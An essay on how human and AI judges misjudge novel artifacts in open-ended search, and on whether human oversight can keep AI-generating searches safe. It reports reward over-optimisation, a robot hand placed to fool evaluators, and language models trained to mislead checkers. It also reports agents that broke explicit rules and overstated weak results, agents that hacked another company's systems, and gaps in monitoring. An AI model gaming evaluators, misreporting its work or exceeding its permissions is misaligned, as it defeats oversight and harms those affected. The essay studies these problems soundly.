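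This does not test extreme novelty, because the program also rewards quotations that appear often on the web, to keep out very obscure ones, and the researchers checked in advance that both options in the first task suited the passage. A reader can also see within seconds whether a quotation works, so in the model's terms the error is small, and a cautious reader has little reason to mark down the unusual option. The 78% may also partly reflect other advantages of the program, since the two quotations came from different systems.

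People wanted less novelty where a mistake could do harm. In a survey of 964 people, Zhang and colleagues found that average preference for novel quotations, on a scale from 1 to 5, was 4.4 for fiction and 2.0 for medical information. Someone steering a search for pictures may therefore welcome novel results that they would reject in a search for treatments.

### Move 37

A well-known case of experts doubting a strong new idea comes from the board game Go. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players. On move 37 of the second game, it placed a stone diagonally above one of Lee's on the fifth line from the edge, where professionals would rarely play at that stage. The commentators on the English broadcast found the move very strange, and one thought it was a mistake. AlphaGo's own model of human play put the chance of a person choosing it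 at about 1 in 10,000. Lee thought for more than ten minutes before replying, and resigned after move 211. Professionals later praised the move and began to study ones like it.

The commentators quickly admired the move once they saw how the stone worked with the rest of the board, so they probably didn't dislike novelty. Their initial doubt is consistent with expecting little from that kind of move and having only a few minutes to look at it. AlphaGo could examine thousands of continuations, which is closer to having many impressions of the move.

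People remember AlphaGo's move 37 because it worked. In the fourth game of the same match, AlphaGo made several other moves that looked odd to the commentators, and those were mistakes that helped Lee win. Counting only the odd moves that turned out well would make experts look much worse at judging novelty than they are. The result of a Go game also gives some evidence about its moves, although winning doesn't prove that any one move was good. There is no comparable result to show whether a strange picture deserved more attention.

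### Do AI judges share the problem?

A preference model may learn people's reluctance to value unfamiliar things along with their tastes, and HPSv3's trouble with deliberately unconventional pictures may be an example. Language models may have a different weakness. Knowledge of the canon helped Gangloff's judge with theorems, but it is little use for judging something nobody has seen before.

A model also needs to understand an artifact before it can value it properly. Zhang and colleagues asked several language models to explain what quotations mean. Given only the words, even GPT-4o fell short of the researchers' standard on the easiest quotations. When the prompt added background such as the period and the themes, all the models improved a great deal, and a small one matched GPT-4o. Some of the gain must come from the themes, which reveal part of the meaning. Still, the results suggest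 that telling an AI judge where a strange artifact came from would make its impression less noisy, just as an explanation helps a person.

None of these experiments compares a model's scores for novel and familiar artifacts of equal quality. A direct test could use old work whose later success is known, but it would have to keep the model from recognising that work.

### What a search throws away, and what it can get back

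If a search keeps only artifacts that a cautious judge values above 1, then in the model it keeps 93% of familiar artifacts of quality 2 but only 7% of equally good novel ones. The search never builds on the artifacts it discards, so it gives no evidence of what they would have led to.

The judge's estimate is the right one for someone who must use the artifact today, but the chance of an exceptional find matters more in a search. After one impression, the judge's estimate still has a variance of 0.8 for a novel artifact and 0.2 for a familiar one. A novel artifact that the judge values at 0.4 therefore has a 3.7% chance of being better than 2, while a familiar one valued at 0.8 has a 0.4% chance. A search could add one standard deviation to each value before deciding what to explore next. The novel artifact would then score 0.4 + 0.89 = 1.29 and the familiar one 0.8 + 0.45 = 1.25, so the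 search would explore the novel one first. This adjustment doesn't correct for people's dislike of novelty, which a search would have to handle separately.

Collecting more ratings helps only if the program accounts for each rater's caution. If 16 people each give the novel artifact a cautious rating, their average will be very close to 0.4, which is precise but far too low. If the program instead collected their raw impressions and shrank the average once, the average would get a weight of 16/20 and the value would be 1.6. Asking raters how sure they are would also let the program undo some of the caution. Either method works only if the raters' errors are independent. Boudreau and colleagues doubt that any amount of averaging would help novel proposals, because experts with the same training tend to misread a new idea in the same way.

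Delaying the decision is another way to gather evidence. A funder who judged the 2001 articles by two years of citations would have dropped many that later did well, and a search that deletes an artifact after one poor rating makes the same mistake much sooner. Gangloff suggests keeping new definitions provisionally, and this applies to pictures and designs too. However, most of what the search keeps will turn out to be poor, and people need time to look at it again.

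The grid in MAP-Elites protects a strange artifact in a different way, since it competes only within its own cell. Judges are equally unsure about everything in that cell, so caution no longer favours one artifact over another, but their choices are less reliable. Between a familiar artifact of quality 2 and one of quality 1, a single impression of each picks the better one 92% of the time. Between two novel ones it does so 64% of the time, and the algorithm then throws the loser away. Keeping several artifacts in each of the least familiar cells would make such losses less permanent. (It would also keep more of the artifacts that judges have wrongly approved.)

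Expert raters should make smaller errors, and Boudreau and colleagues found signs that their judgements were more discerning, especially among the best proposals. Experts were also harsher. Reviewers whose own work was closest to a proposal scored it about one point lower than those whose work was furthest from it. A program that mixes experts and outsiders should therefore compare each person's scores with that person's own average, or artifacts rated by experts will be ranked too low. There was no sign that closer experts penalised novelty less, but the estimate is too imprecise to support a firm conclusion.

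Citation data are a reason to ask outsiders, as well as specialists, for feedback. Highly novel articles owed their success to citations from other fields. In their own field, they were less likely than ordinary articles to be among the most cited for the first seven years. A specialist is better able to find the error in a strange proof or design, but someone from another field may be the first to have a use for it.

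## What happens when judges approve things that are not good?

A search can also make the opposite mistake and keep artifacts that judges approved but shouldn't have. This can happen by chance alone, because a program that picks the highest-scoring artifact from a large batch tends to pick one whose score is too high.

Suppose again that quality follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and that each impression adds a random error with variance $\sigma^2$. The program takes impressions at face value and keeps the highest of $N$ candidates. If $a_N$ is the average maximum of $N$ draws from a standard bell curve (3.85 for 10,000 draws), then on average the winner has

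$$\text{score} = a_N\sqrt{1+\sigma^2}, \qquad \text{quality} = \frac{a_N}{\sqrt{1+\sigma^2}}$$

| Candidates | Score, error variance 0.25 | Quality | Score, error variance 4 | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.8 | 2.2 | 5.6 | 1.1 |
| 10,000 | 4.3 | 3.4 | 8.6 | 1.7 |
| 1,000,000 | 5.4 | 4.3 | 10.9 | 2.2 |

With the noisier judge, searching a million candidates instead of 100 raises the winner's score by 5.3 points but its quality by only about 1. The extra search still helps, but as the search grows, the winner's score overstates its quality by more.

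The problem gets worse when candidates that are easy to judge compete with ones that are hard to judge. Suppose 9,900 of the 10,000 candidates are familiar, with error variance 0.25, and 100 are strange, with error variance 4. The best familiar candidate scores about 4.3 and the best strange one about 5.6. The strange one usually wins, although it is worth only 1.1 and the familiar one is worth 3.4. A search that relies on raw impressions therefore drifts towards the candidates its judges understand least. Shrinking each impression according to its reliability, as the cautious judge in the previous section does, ranks the two correctly. This caution protects a search from bad strange artifacts, though it also makes people overlook good ones.

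### A hand in front of the camera

Random errors by judges favour no particular kind of artifact. Real judges also have blind spots, which lead them to misjudge every artifact of a certain kind in the same way, and a search can find these blind spots.

Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained simulated robots by showing people pairs of short clips and asking which came closer to the goal (*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, 2017). The researchers fitted a model to these answers and used it to train the robots. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the robots' interactions with their environments. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), teaching a robot to backflip took about 900 answers and less than an hour of one person's time, while the robot practised for about 70 simulated hours.

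A robot that was supposed to grasp objects learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding the object. This didn't require any intention to deceive. Appearing to grasp something from one angle is probably easier than grasping it, and the evaluators couldn't tell the two apart. OpenAI's researchers addressed this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped the evaluators judge depth. They don't report how often the robot did this before or after the change.

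### Starfish that only a classifier can see

Automatic judges make stranger mistakes. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) ran MAP-Elites with an image classifier as the judge, trained on 1.3 million photographs of 1,000 kinds of object. The archive had one cell for each kind, and a picture's quality in a cell was the classifier's confidence that it showed that object. The pictures came from the same type of drawing network that Picbreeder's users had used to breed recognisable pictures, so the researchers hoped to get recognisable ones too.

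After 5,000 generations the classifier's median confidence was 88%, about the same as for real photographs, but people could not recognise most of the pictures. The "starfish" had the blue of water and the orange of a starfish, and the "baseball" had red stitching on a white background. Nguyen and colleagues argue that a classifier only has to tell the 1,000 objects apart, so a picture can score highly by having features unique to baseballs, even if it doesn't show a baseball. Many of the pictures also repeated one pattern, and removing some of the copies often lowered the confidence slightly.

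The classifier was harder to fool when each pixel was evolved separately. Median confidence was 22% after 20,000 generations, although for 45 kinds of object, pictures that looked like static still reached 99% or more. A simpler network that recognises handwritten digits was much easier to fool. Within 50 generations, it was 99.99% confident that unrecognisable images were digits.

Some of these pictures resembled their object once the viewer knew the label. The researchers also submitted pictures to a selective art competition at the University of Wyoming Art Museum, which accepted and displayed them. A poor picture of a starfish can still be worth keeping, so whether a judge's approval is a mistake depends on what the search is for.

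The same researchers developed this more hopeful side in a companion paper, *Innovation Engines* (2015). *Toward A Neuro-inspired Creative Decoder* (2019) describes the Innovation Engine as an evolutionary algorithm that promotes variety, combined with a deep classifier that decides which results are interesting enough to keep. It is therefore the same kind of search that produced the fooling images, and it works only to the extent that the classifier's confidence matches what people see. Earle and colleagues consider the images from their Picbreeder replication much more interesting than the Innovation Engine's, though the replication also produced uninterpretable patterns.

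Judges designed to measure creativity directly can also reward noise. *Seeking the Unfamiliar but Memorable* (2026) lets a small network practise reconstructing a new image and rewards the image according to how much the network improves, which is meant to favour images that are unfamiliar but quick to learn. For one such judge, raw improvement scored very noisy images too highly because the network's starting error on them was so large. In an invented example, if practice cuts the error on a noisy image from 1.0 to 0.7 and on an unusual but clear digit from 0.3 to 0.1, the noise scores 0.3 and the digit 0.2. Dividing by the starting error would reverse the order, giving 30% for the noise and 67% for the digit.

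### How far a preference model can be trusted

Measuring this kind of failure precisely requires knowing the true quality of every artifact, and collecting that many human judgements is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided this expense by using a large preference model in place of human judges. They trained much smaller models on 90,000 of its comparisons between chatbot answers, optimised answers against a small model, and checked the results with the large one.

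When the program picked the best of $n$ answers, the true gain followed

$$R = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}}$$

Here $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence between the program's choices and the generator's ordinary output, $\alpha$ is the initial rate of improvement, and $\beta$ sets how quickly that rate falls as $d$ grows. With invented values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the gain peaks at 1.25 when the program picks from about 1,400 answers. Picking from 60,000 lowers the gain to 1.16, although the small model's score still rises. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, then tested its predictions on 60,000.

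They point out that independent bell-curve noise can't explain the fall, because under that assumption true quality always rises with the score. They attribute the fall mostly to answers unlike those the small model learned from. If longer answers were usually better in its training data, it may keep rewarding length after the extra words stop helping. Correcting for a single feature like this may not be enough. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same over-optimisation in methods that train directly on people's choices without a separate preference model. Correcting for length didn't fix it and may have made it worse.

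Neither study gives a clean rule for how much optimisation a given amount of feedback can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one. In their model, with $M$ comparisons, an optimisation budget $K$ (the largest KL divergence allowed), a spread of true quality $\sigma$, and a chance $p$ that any given answer is relevant to the task, the gain can't exceed

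$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

Once $K$ passes the second term, more optimisation can't raise the ceiling. Only more data can, and it does so slowly. If every answer is relevant ($p = 1$), going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the ceiling by about a quarter.

The tests of the rule used a 70-billion-parameter model in place of people and preference models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The best gain from each preference model grew roughly with $\sqrt{\ln M}$. The fit was reported to explain 97% to 99% of the variation, but this holds only for the runs with error-free labels. With noisy labels, it explained about 95% to 96%. For the smallest model, a plain logarithm fitted equally well, so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for the exact formula.

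### When people are the ones who are fooled

In these experiments, a model stands in for the human judges, and its judgments count as correct by definition. Gao and colleagues name this as their main limitation and cite the robot hand as an example of what the setup leaves out.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked 35 experienced readers and 10 programming students to judge a language model's answers before and after the model was trained on a reward meant to imitate human approval. The readers had three minutes to check an answer about a long passage, and the students had ten minutes to check a program. After training, the answers were barely more correct, but people approved them more often. The last two columns give the share of wrong answers that people accepted.

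| Reward used in training | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong answers accepted before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model of evaluators' judgements on this reading task | 6.0 | 41.0 | 65.1 |
| Model of votes on Chatbot Arena, a public comparison site | 9.4 | 46.7 | 70.2 |
| Passing the two easiest tests of a program | 14.3 | 29.6 | 47.9 |

These numbers are now in doubt. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the code and argue that much of the result may be explained by major bugs that made the training unrealistic and easy to exploit. When they corrected one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. They did not rerun the others, so the question is still open, but the table is weak evidence about ordinary preference training.

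The programming result is also partly due to the experiment's design. In a pilot, the students typically checked a program with two or three simple tests. Wen and colleagues then trained the model to pass the two easiest tests, which is almost exactly the check the students would use. In one example, the trained model did better than the original on a student's own tests but passed only 26.8% of the full set, compared with 58.3% for the original. This is good evidence that optimising for a shallow check makes the check useless, but much weaker evidence that standard training teaches models to mislead people.

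### Comparing the remedies

Judging candidates again is a good way to correct for luck. In the example with 10,000 candidates and error variance 4, the winner scored 8.6, but a second independent impression of it would average 1.7, exposing the inflated score. If the program gets a second impression of only the top 100 candidates and picks the one with the best combined score, the winner's quality rises from 1.7 to about 2.2, nearly as much as from judging all 10,000 twice. Rechecking matters even more in an archive. In MAP-Elites, an artifact with a score of 8.6 and a quality of 1.7 will keep almost every better candidate out of its cell until someone judges it again.

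New judgements should also help when a search moves away from what the preference model has learned. Gao and colleagues calculate that, for reinforcement learning, splitting the same distance $d$ into $k$ rounds and training a new preference model for each adds $\beta d \ln k$ to the true gain. Ten rounds would add $2.3\,\beta d$. They did not test this, and the calculation assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same from round to round.

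New judgements don't remove a blind spot that every judge shares. Christiano and colleagues' system kept asking for comparisons throughout training, but the robot still learned behaviour that misled the evaluators, because they all watched from the same position.

Nguyen and colleagues had mixed results when they retrained their classifiers to recognise fooling images as a separate class. The photograph classifier's median confidence in newly evolved images fell from 88% to 12%, but 15 rounds of retraining made no difference to the digit reader. The retrained photograph classifier also put 45 of 70 recognisable images that people had bred on Picbreeder in the fooling class. A search using this judge would have rejected much of what made Picbreeder interesting.

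Using several judges helps only to the extent that their errors differ. Suppose five judges, each with error variance 4, rate the 10,000 candidates, and the program picks the one with the highest average rating. If their errors are independent, the winner's quality rises from 1.7 with one judge to 2.9. If half of the error variance is common to all five, it rises only to 2.1. Nguyen and colleagues averaged the confidence of three classifiers with different designs, but evolution still found images that scored at least 90% for 231 of the 1,000 objects. Research on language models cited by Aouad and colleagues also found that combining several preference models reduces over-optimisation but does not eliminate it.

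An average can hide disagreement that a program ought to act on. If three classifiers are 100%, 100% and 70% confident, the average is 90% but the lowest score is 70%. Using the lowest score makes sense for checking whether a program works or a picture shows a starfish. For matters of taste, it would favour a compromise such as design C even more strongly than an average does.

Limiting optimisation is the easiest remedy to apply, but it requires knowing where to set the limit. Gao and colleagues found that a penalty on KL divergence did no better than stopping early. Aouad and colleagues' bounds are wide and give only rough guidance. With 10,000 comparisons and every answer relevant, the possible gain could stop growing anywhere between about 400 and about 54,000 candidates. Limiting distance from the starting point also suits open-ended search poorly, because each new artifact builds on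 earlier ones and is supposed to end up far from the start.

Letting judges abstain should help when they know they can't tell whether a candidate is good. In the mixed batch, if judges declined to score the 100 strange candidates, the program would keep the familiar winner worth 3.4 instead of a strange one worth 1.1. It should then set the strange candidates aside for a closer look, or abstaining becomes another way of discarding everything new. None of these studies tested this, and Wen and colleagues discouraged it. In their programming task, a student who claimed certainty earned $9 if right and $1 if wrong, while one who admitted being unsure earned $2. A student who tossed a coin and claimed certainty would earn $5 on average. Abstaining also can't help when a judge feels sure and is wrong, as the robot's evaluators may have been.

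The most direct remedy is a check that doesn't depend on impressions. When Wen and colleagues trained their models on actual correctness, the models became more accurate and their remaining errors misled people far less often. This result comes from the same disputed study, but it fits with the programming task, where the full set of tests caught errors that the students missed. For the robot, a program could check whether the object rises when the hand does, and Lean can check whether a proof is valid.

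Nobody can test a picture this way. The closest substitute may be to see what people do with it later, such as whether someone who hasn't seen its score chooses to branch from it.

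## Can human oversight keep AI-generating algorithms safe?

Some open-ended searches produce AI systems, which can act, so wrongly approving one can do more harm than wrongly approving a picture in an archive. In *AI-GAs*, Clune (2019) proposes using such a search, which he calls an AI-generating algorithm, to create general AI, meaning AI at least as smart as people.

### Algorithms that search for AI

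Most researchers build AI by hand. They invent components, such as ways for a network to remember or explore, in the hope that somebody will eventually combine them. Clune lists dozens of these components and thinks that combining them could take a very large team years or decades. An AI-generating algorithm would do as much of this work as possible automatically, in three parts:

1. Architectures. The algorithm searches for ways to wire up neural networks.
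2. Learning methods. It searches for the rules by which those networks learn.
3. Environments. It generates the worlds and problems they learn from. Clune considered this the hardest part and the least studied.

Clune argues that learned solutions have repeatedly replaced hand-designed ones, as they did in computer vision. He points out that Darwinian evolution, a very simple algorithm, has already produced general intelligence. But evolution needed an enormous amount of computation, so its success doesn't show that repeating it is feasible. Clune thinks AI-generating algorithms will probably beat building AI by hand, though he is highly uncertain, and he expects the result to be a complex machine whose inner workings we don't understand.

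Parts of an AI-generating algorithm exist. Faldor and colleagues' system writes its own training tasks. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) describes a system that keeps an archive of coding agents, which are AI programs that write software. In each round, the system picks parents from the archive, and each parent modifies its own code to produce a new agent. The system is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that would rewrite itself only after proving that the change would help. As *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) explains, the Darwin Gödel Machine tests changes instead of proving that they help.

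In this search, scores on two programming benchmarks, rather than human preferences, determine which agents stay in the archive, according to Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* The search doesn't wait for a person to read the new code, although the archive's family tree would help a reviewer trace a worrying change to the agent where it first appeared. People have more control through the rules for maintaining the archive and choosing parents, which the agents can't edit. That control may not last, because the developers leave making those rules editable to future work, and two other systems, Gödel Agent and Hyperagents, can already rewrite the procedure by which they modify themselves.

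### How people would step in

*Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) distinguishes what a designer wants, what the search rewards and what the resulting agents pursue. Evolution, for example, rewarded survival and reproduction but produced people who use birth control. Designers have less direct control over an open-ended search than over an ordinary one, because it rewards whatever they hope will lead to their goal rather than something close to the goal itself.

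Ecoffet and colleagues suggest that people could choose which agents reproduce, change the rewards during the search, stop an agent that is causing problems, or continue breeding the agents that the search produces. Their evidence from animals is mixed. Breeders produced tame foxes in only 30 generations, but an attempt to increase honey production led to "killer bees", and cane toads released in Australia did great ecological damage without solving the problem they were meant to solve. A breeder can check each fox before letting it reproduce, whereas nobody could inspect or recall the toads once they had spread. This favours shaping agents while they are still confined, but Ecoffet and colleagues say they have few confident recommendations.

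Hughes and colleagues suggest two ways to help the people directing a system understand what it makes: developing tools that explain its products, or designing the system to teach its observers.

In *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025) want people to monitor artifacts, limit which ones the search may build on, and intervene when they detect unsafe behaviour. Because people can't check everything, cheap automatic monitors would screen every artifact and pass worrying ones to more capable or more expensive supervisors.

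All of these plans need somebody to see a harmful artifact, understand it, judge its consequences correctly and act in time. The chance $c$ of stopping it is therefore a product:

$$c = P(\text{see}) \times P(\text{understand} \mid \text{see}) \times P(\text{judge} \mid \text{understand}) \times P(\text{act} \mid \text{judge})$$

If each step succeeds 90% of the time, people stop 66% of harmful artifacts. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, people stop 96%, but the chance of stopping ten harmful artifacts in a row is only 67%. That 67% is correct only if the ten cases are independent. In practice, one unfamiliar kind of artifact could get past the overseers every time.

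### Seeing the artifact

People can give preference feedback only on what they look at, and an AI company's agents already do far more than people can watch. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports figures that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published in September 2026. About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An automatic monitor checks every action before it happens. Anthropic analysed more than a billion of the agents' decisions from August and found that the monitor had blocked about one in 47,000, or at least 21,000 in total. Checking a billion decisions by hand, at ten seconds each, would take 2.8 million hours, which is the full-time work of about 17,000 people for a month.

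A second monitor examines the agents' work afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automatic review. About 50 of those reach a person. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* puts the flagged share at one or two per thousand, which implies 50 to 100 million transcripts a week. A person therefore sees about one in every one to two million through this channel, though staff presumably also read the work of agents they launched themselves. The 50 cases should be far more informative than a random sample, but they are the ones the monitors rank as most urgent. The published figures don't include how many problems the monitors missed.

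Similarity judgements might help more here than ratings. A map like the one Ding and colleagues trained could identify artifacts that are far from anything people have examined. This would partly meet Hughes and colleagues' demand that a system alert its users to unexpected artifacts, but the map would miss a harmful artifact that looks ordinary.

### Understanding it

People can rate agents they don't understand, and rating them doesn't provide that understanding. Hughes and colleagues argue that a system people can't follow would also stop being open-ended for them, because they could no longer learn from its history. This gives developers a practical reason to keep their systems understandable, but a limited one. A system could still meet the definition of open-endedness if people got better at predicting its agents' benchmark scores without knowing how any of the agents work.

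Kirgis and colleagues' experiment shows how much effort careful judgement takes. They took the research questions from two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but not made public. One was about the personas of language models and the other about detecting when new data differ from what a model was built for. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and separate computing credit to write a paper on each question. The original authors then graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would.

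They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, and their first ideas resembled the authors' own. But they dropped those ideas after small, weak tests and presented the failures as substantial findings. The agents left more than half of their model budget unspent. They also broke explicit rules on exploration time and paper length, which suggests that written instructions may not steer agents reliably.

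An AI reviewer that the agents consulted never accepted a draft, and it raised many of the experts' criticisms. But it mixed them with minor complaints, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Another AI reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave its verdict too much weight. Automatic reviewers could still be useful in a layered system like Sheth and colleagues', but this test can't show how accurate they are, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejects everything would have looked just as good.

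Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written them. A different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in similar ways on a repeat of one task. The graders had spent months on the same questions, and reviews this thorough take days, so Kirgis and colleagues could study only two papers. People can't review every agent this thoroughly when a search produces thousands.

### Judging what it leads to

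People judging an agent may not foresee that it will have a harmful descendant. Similarly, one ancestor of Picbreeder's skull image looked like a dish, and nobody who liked the dish had reason to expect a skull. Although a picture's rating gives some information about whether people will like its offspring, an agent's rating gives no information about whether a later agent will be dangerous, and people could approve every step that leads to a dangerous agent.

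Sheth and colleagues write this problem as a formula. Let $R_t(A)$ be the harm that an observer at time $t$ expects from artifact $A$, and $\epsilon$ the most that is acceptable. A safety certificate fails if

$$\exists\, t < t' < t^*: \quad R_t(A_{t'}) \le \epsilon \ \text{ and } \ R_t(A_{t^*}) > \epsilon$$

The formula defines a failure as one artifact looking acceptable and a later one not. But the observer makes both estimates at time $t$, and so already expects trouble from the later artifact. The formula excludes the worse case, in which the observer wrongly expects little harm from either.

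Judging whole lines of descent would suit the problem better. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by scoring how productively each clade, meaning an ancestor and all its descendants, improves itself. A safety version could track how often an agent's descendants fail safety tests and stop extending a line when failures become common. Measuring the failure rate would require producing and testing some of the descendants, so they would have to run somewhere they could do no damage.

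Sheth and colleagues also propose budgets that limit how much more complex or novel each artifact may be than the last. These budgets slow the search but don't limit how far it can eventually go. If each step may add 1% to an artifact's complexity, the artifact can become 2.7 times as complex after 100 steps and about 21,000 times as complex after 1,000. The slower pace helps only if reviewers use the extra time.

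### Acting in time

Preference feedback does let people stop a line of artifacts, because if nobody picks an artifact, it has no descendants in that search. This is usually enough for pictures, but people can often judge an agent only after running it, and running it may cause the harm. Ecoffet and colleagues therefore propose a benchmark for "selective discovery", in which a MAP-Elites search must find good artifacts for a list of wanted cells without ever finding a good one for a list of forbidden cells. A search that met this test would avoid dangerous artifacts without waiting for anyone to reject them.

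Reviewing late also leaves more to undo. If every agent in an archive gets two new offspring in the round after it appears, an agent that reviewers miss has 62 descendants after five rounds, and removing only the original would leave them all in place.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives two examples of people intervening. In July the company paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment for two weeks, after its agents had broken into another company's systems. The pause shows that a large developer can stop, but it came after the damage. In August OpenAI found early signs that a model called Astra might have critical hacking abilities, and restricted it to more secure research environments. The computing power used by Astra-class models fell by 59% in the following week. Use by other models rose by 17%, which made up for about 85% of the fall and implies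 that the total dropped by only about 2%. The restriction worked on Astra, but it hardly reduced the amount of training that people had to oversee.

### Is choosing the direction enough?

OpenAI argues that people can set priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to "scale, pause, or deploy" without checking everything. The company's data offer some support. High-level planning made up only a tiny share of what its agents wrote, and over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Kirgis and colleagues' results are also consistent with this view, since their agents lacked the judgement that people would supply.

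Anthropic describes a similar arrangement. By its own measure, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude could do most of a task from a general request while a person supervised. The Decoder reports that Anthropic considers itself on a path where people keep control of the direction and a company of 100 could do the work of 10,000. Each person would then direct the work of 100, and would presumably know much less about any part of it than a manager who had done that work.

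The companies made these measurements themselves. Business Today notes that there is no standard method for making them, and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work is a risk. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access comparable to its employees', which would at least let someone else check the results.

The case for human direction also relies partly on agents being bad at directing research, and that may change. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that AI systems went from reproducing the results of published research about 20% of the time in 2024 to saturating the benchmark fifteen months later. Because a program can check a reproduction, this progress is weak evidence of how soon agents will learn to choose good research questions. If they do learn, developers' reason for keeping people in charge would have to be safety.

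People who doubt that setting a research direction is enough point to the volume and novelty of the work AI does. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Anthropic itself has warned that AI's growing part in the work could make more capable systems harder to understand or control. Someone who approves a research direction also approves, unseen, whatever methods and agents the search produces.

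Competition adds pressure to cut the checking that remains. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic. As agents write code faster, skipping review saves a larger share of a project's time. For example, if a project takes 80 hours of writing and 20 hours of review, skipping the review saves a fifth of the time. If agents make the writing ten times faster, the project takes 28 hours with review and 8 without, so a rival that skips review finishes 3.5 times as fast.

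Sheth and colleagues claim that speed, novelty and safety always trade off, so that improving any two makes the third worse. They argue for this claim but don't demonstrate it, and it is probably too strong. For example, a proof checker makes mathematics both faster and safer to rely on. The trade-off is much more plausible where no such check exists, as with the long-term effects of a new kind of agent.

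Agreements between companies could reduce the pressure, but their leaders disagree about what is needed. Bloomberg's Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for government regulation and a broader slowdown. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia argued that companies would pace themselves safely, while President Trump rejected new rules.

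Anthropic's automation scale has one level above "leads". At that level, a system would find the problem, decide what work was needed, do and test that work, and deploy the result. People would no longer make the decisions that OpenAI says they still make. Anthropic says Claude hasn't reached this level in any area the company measured.
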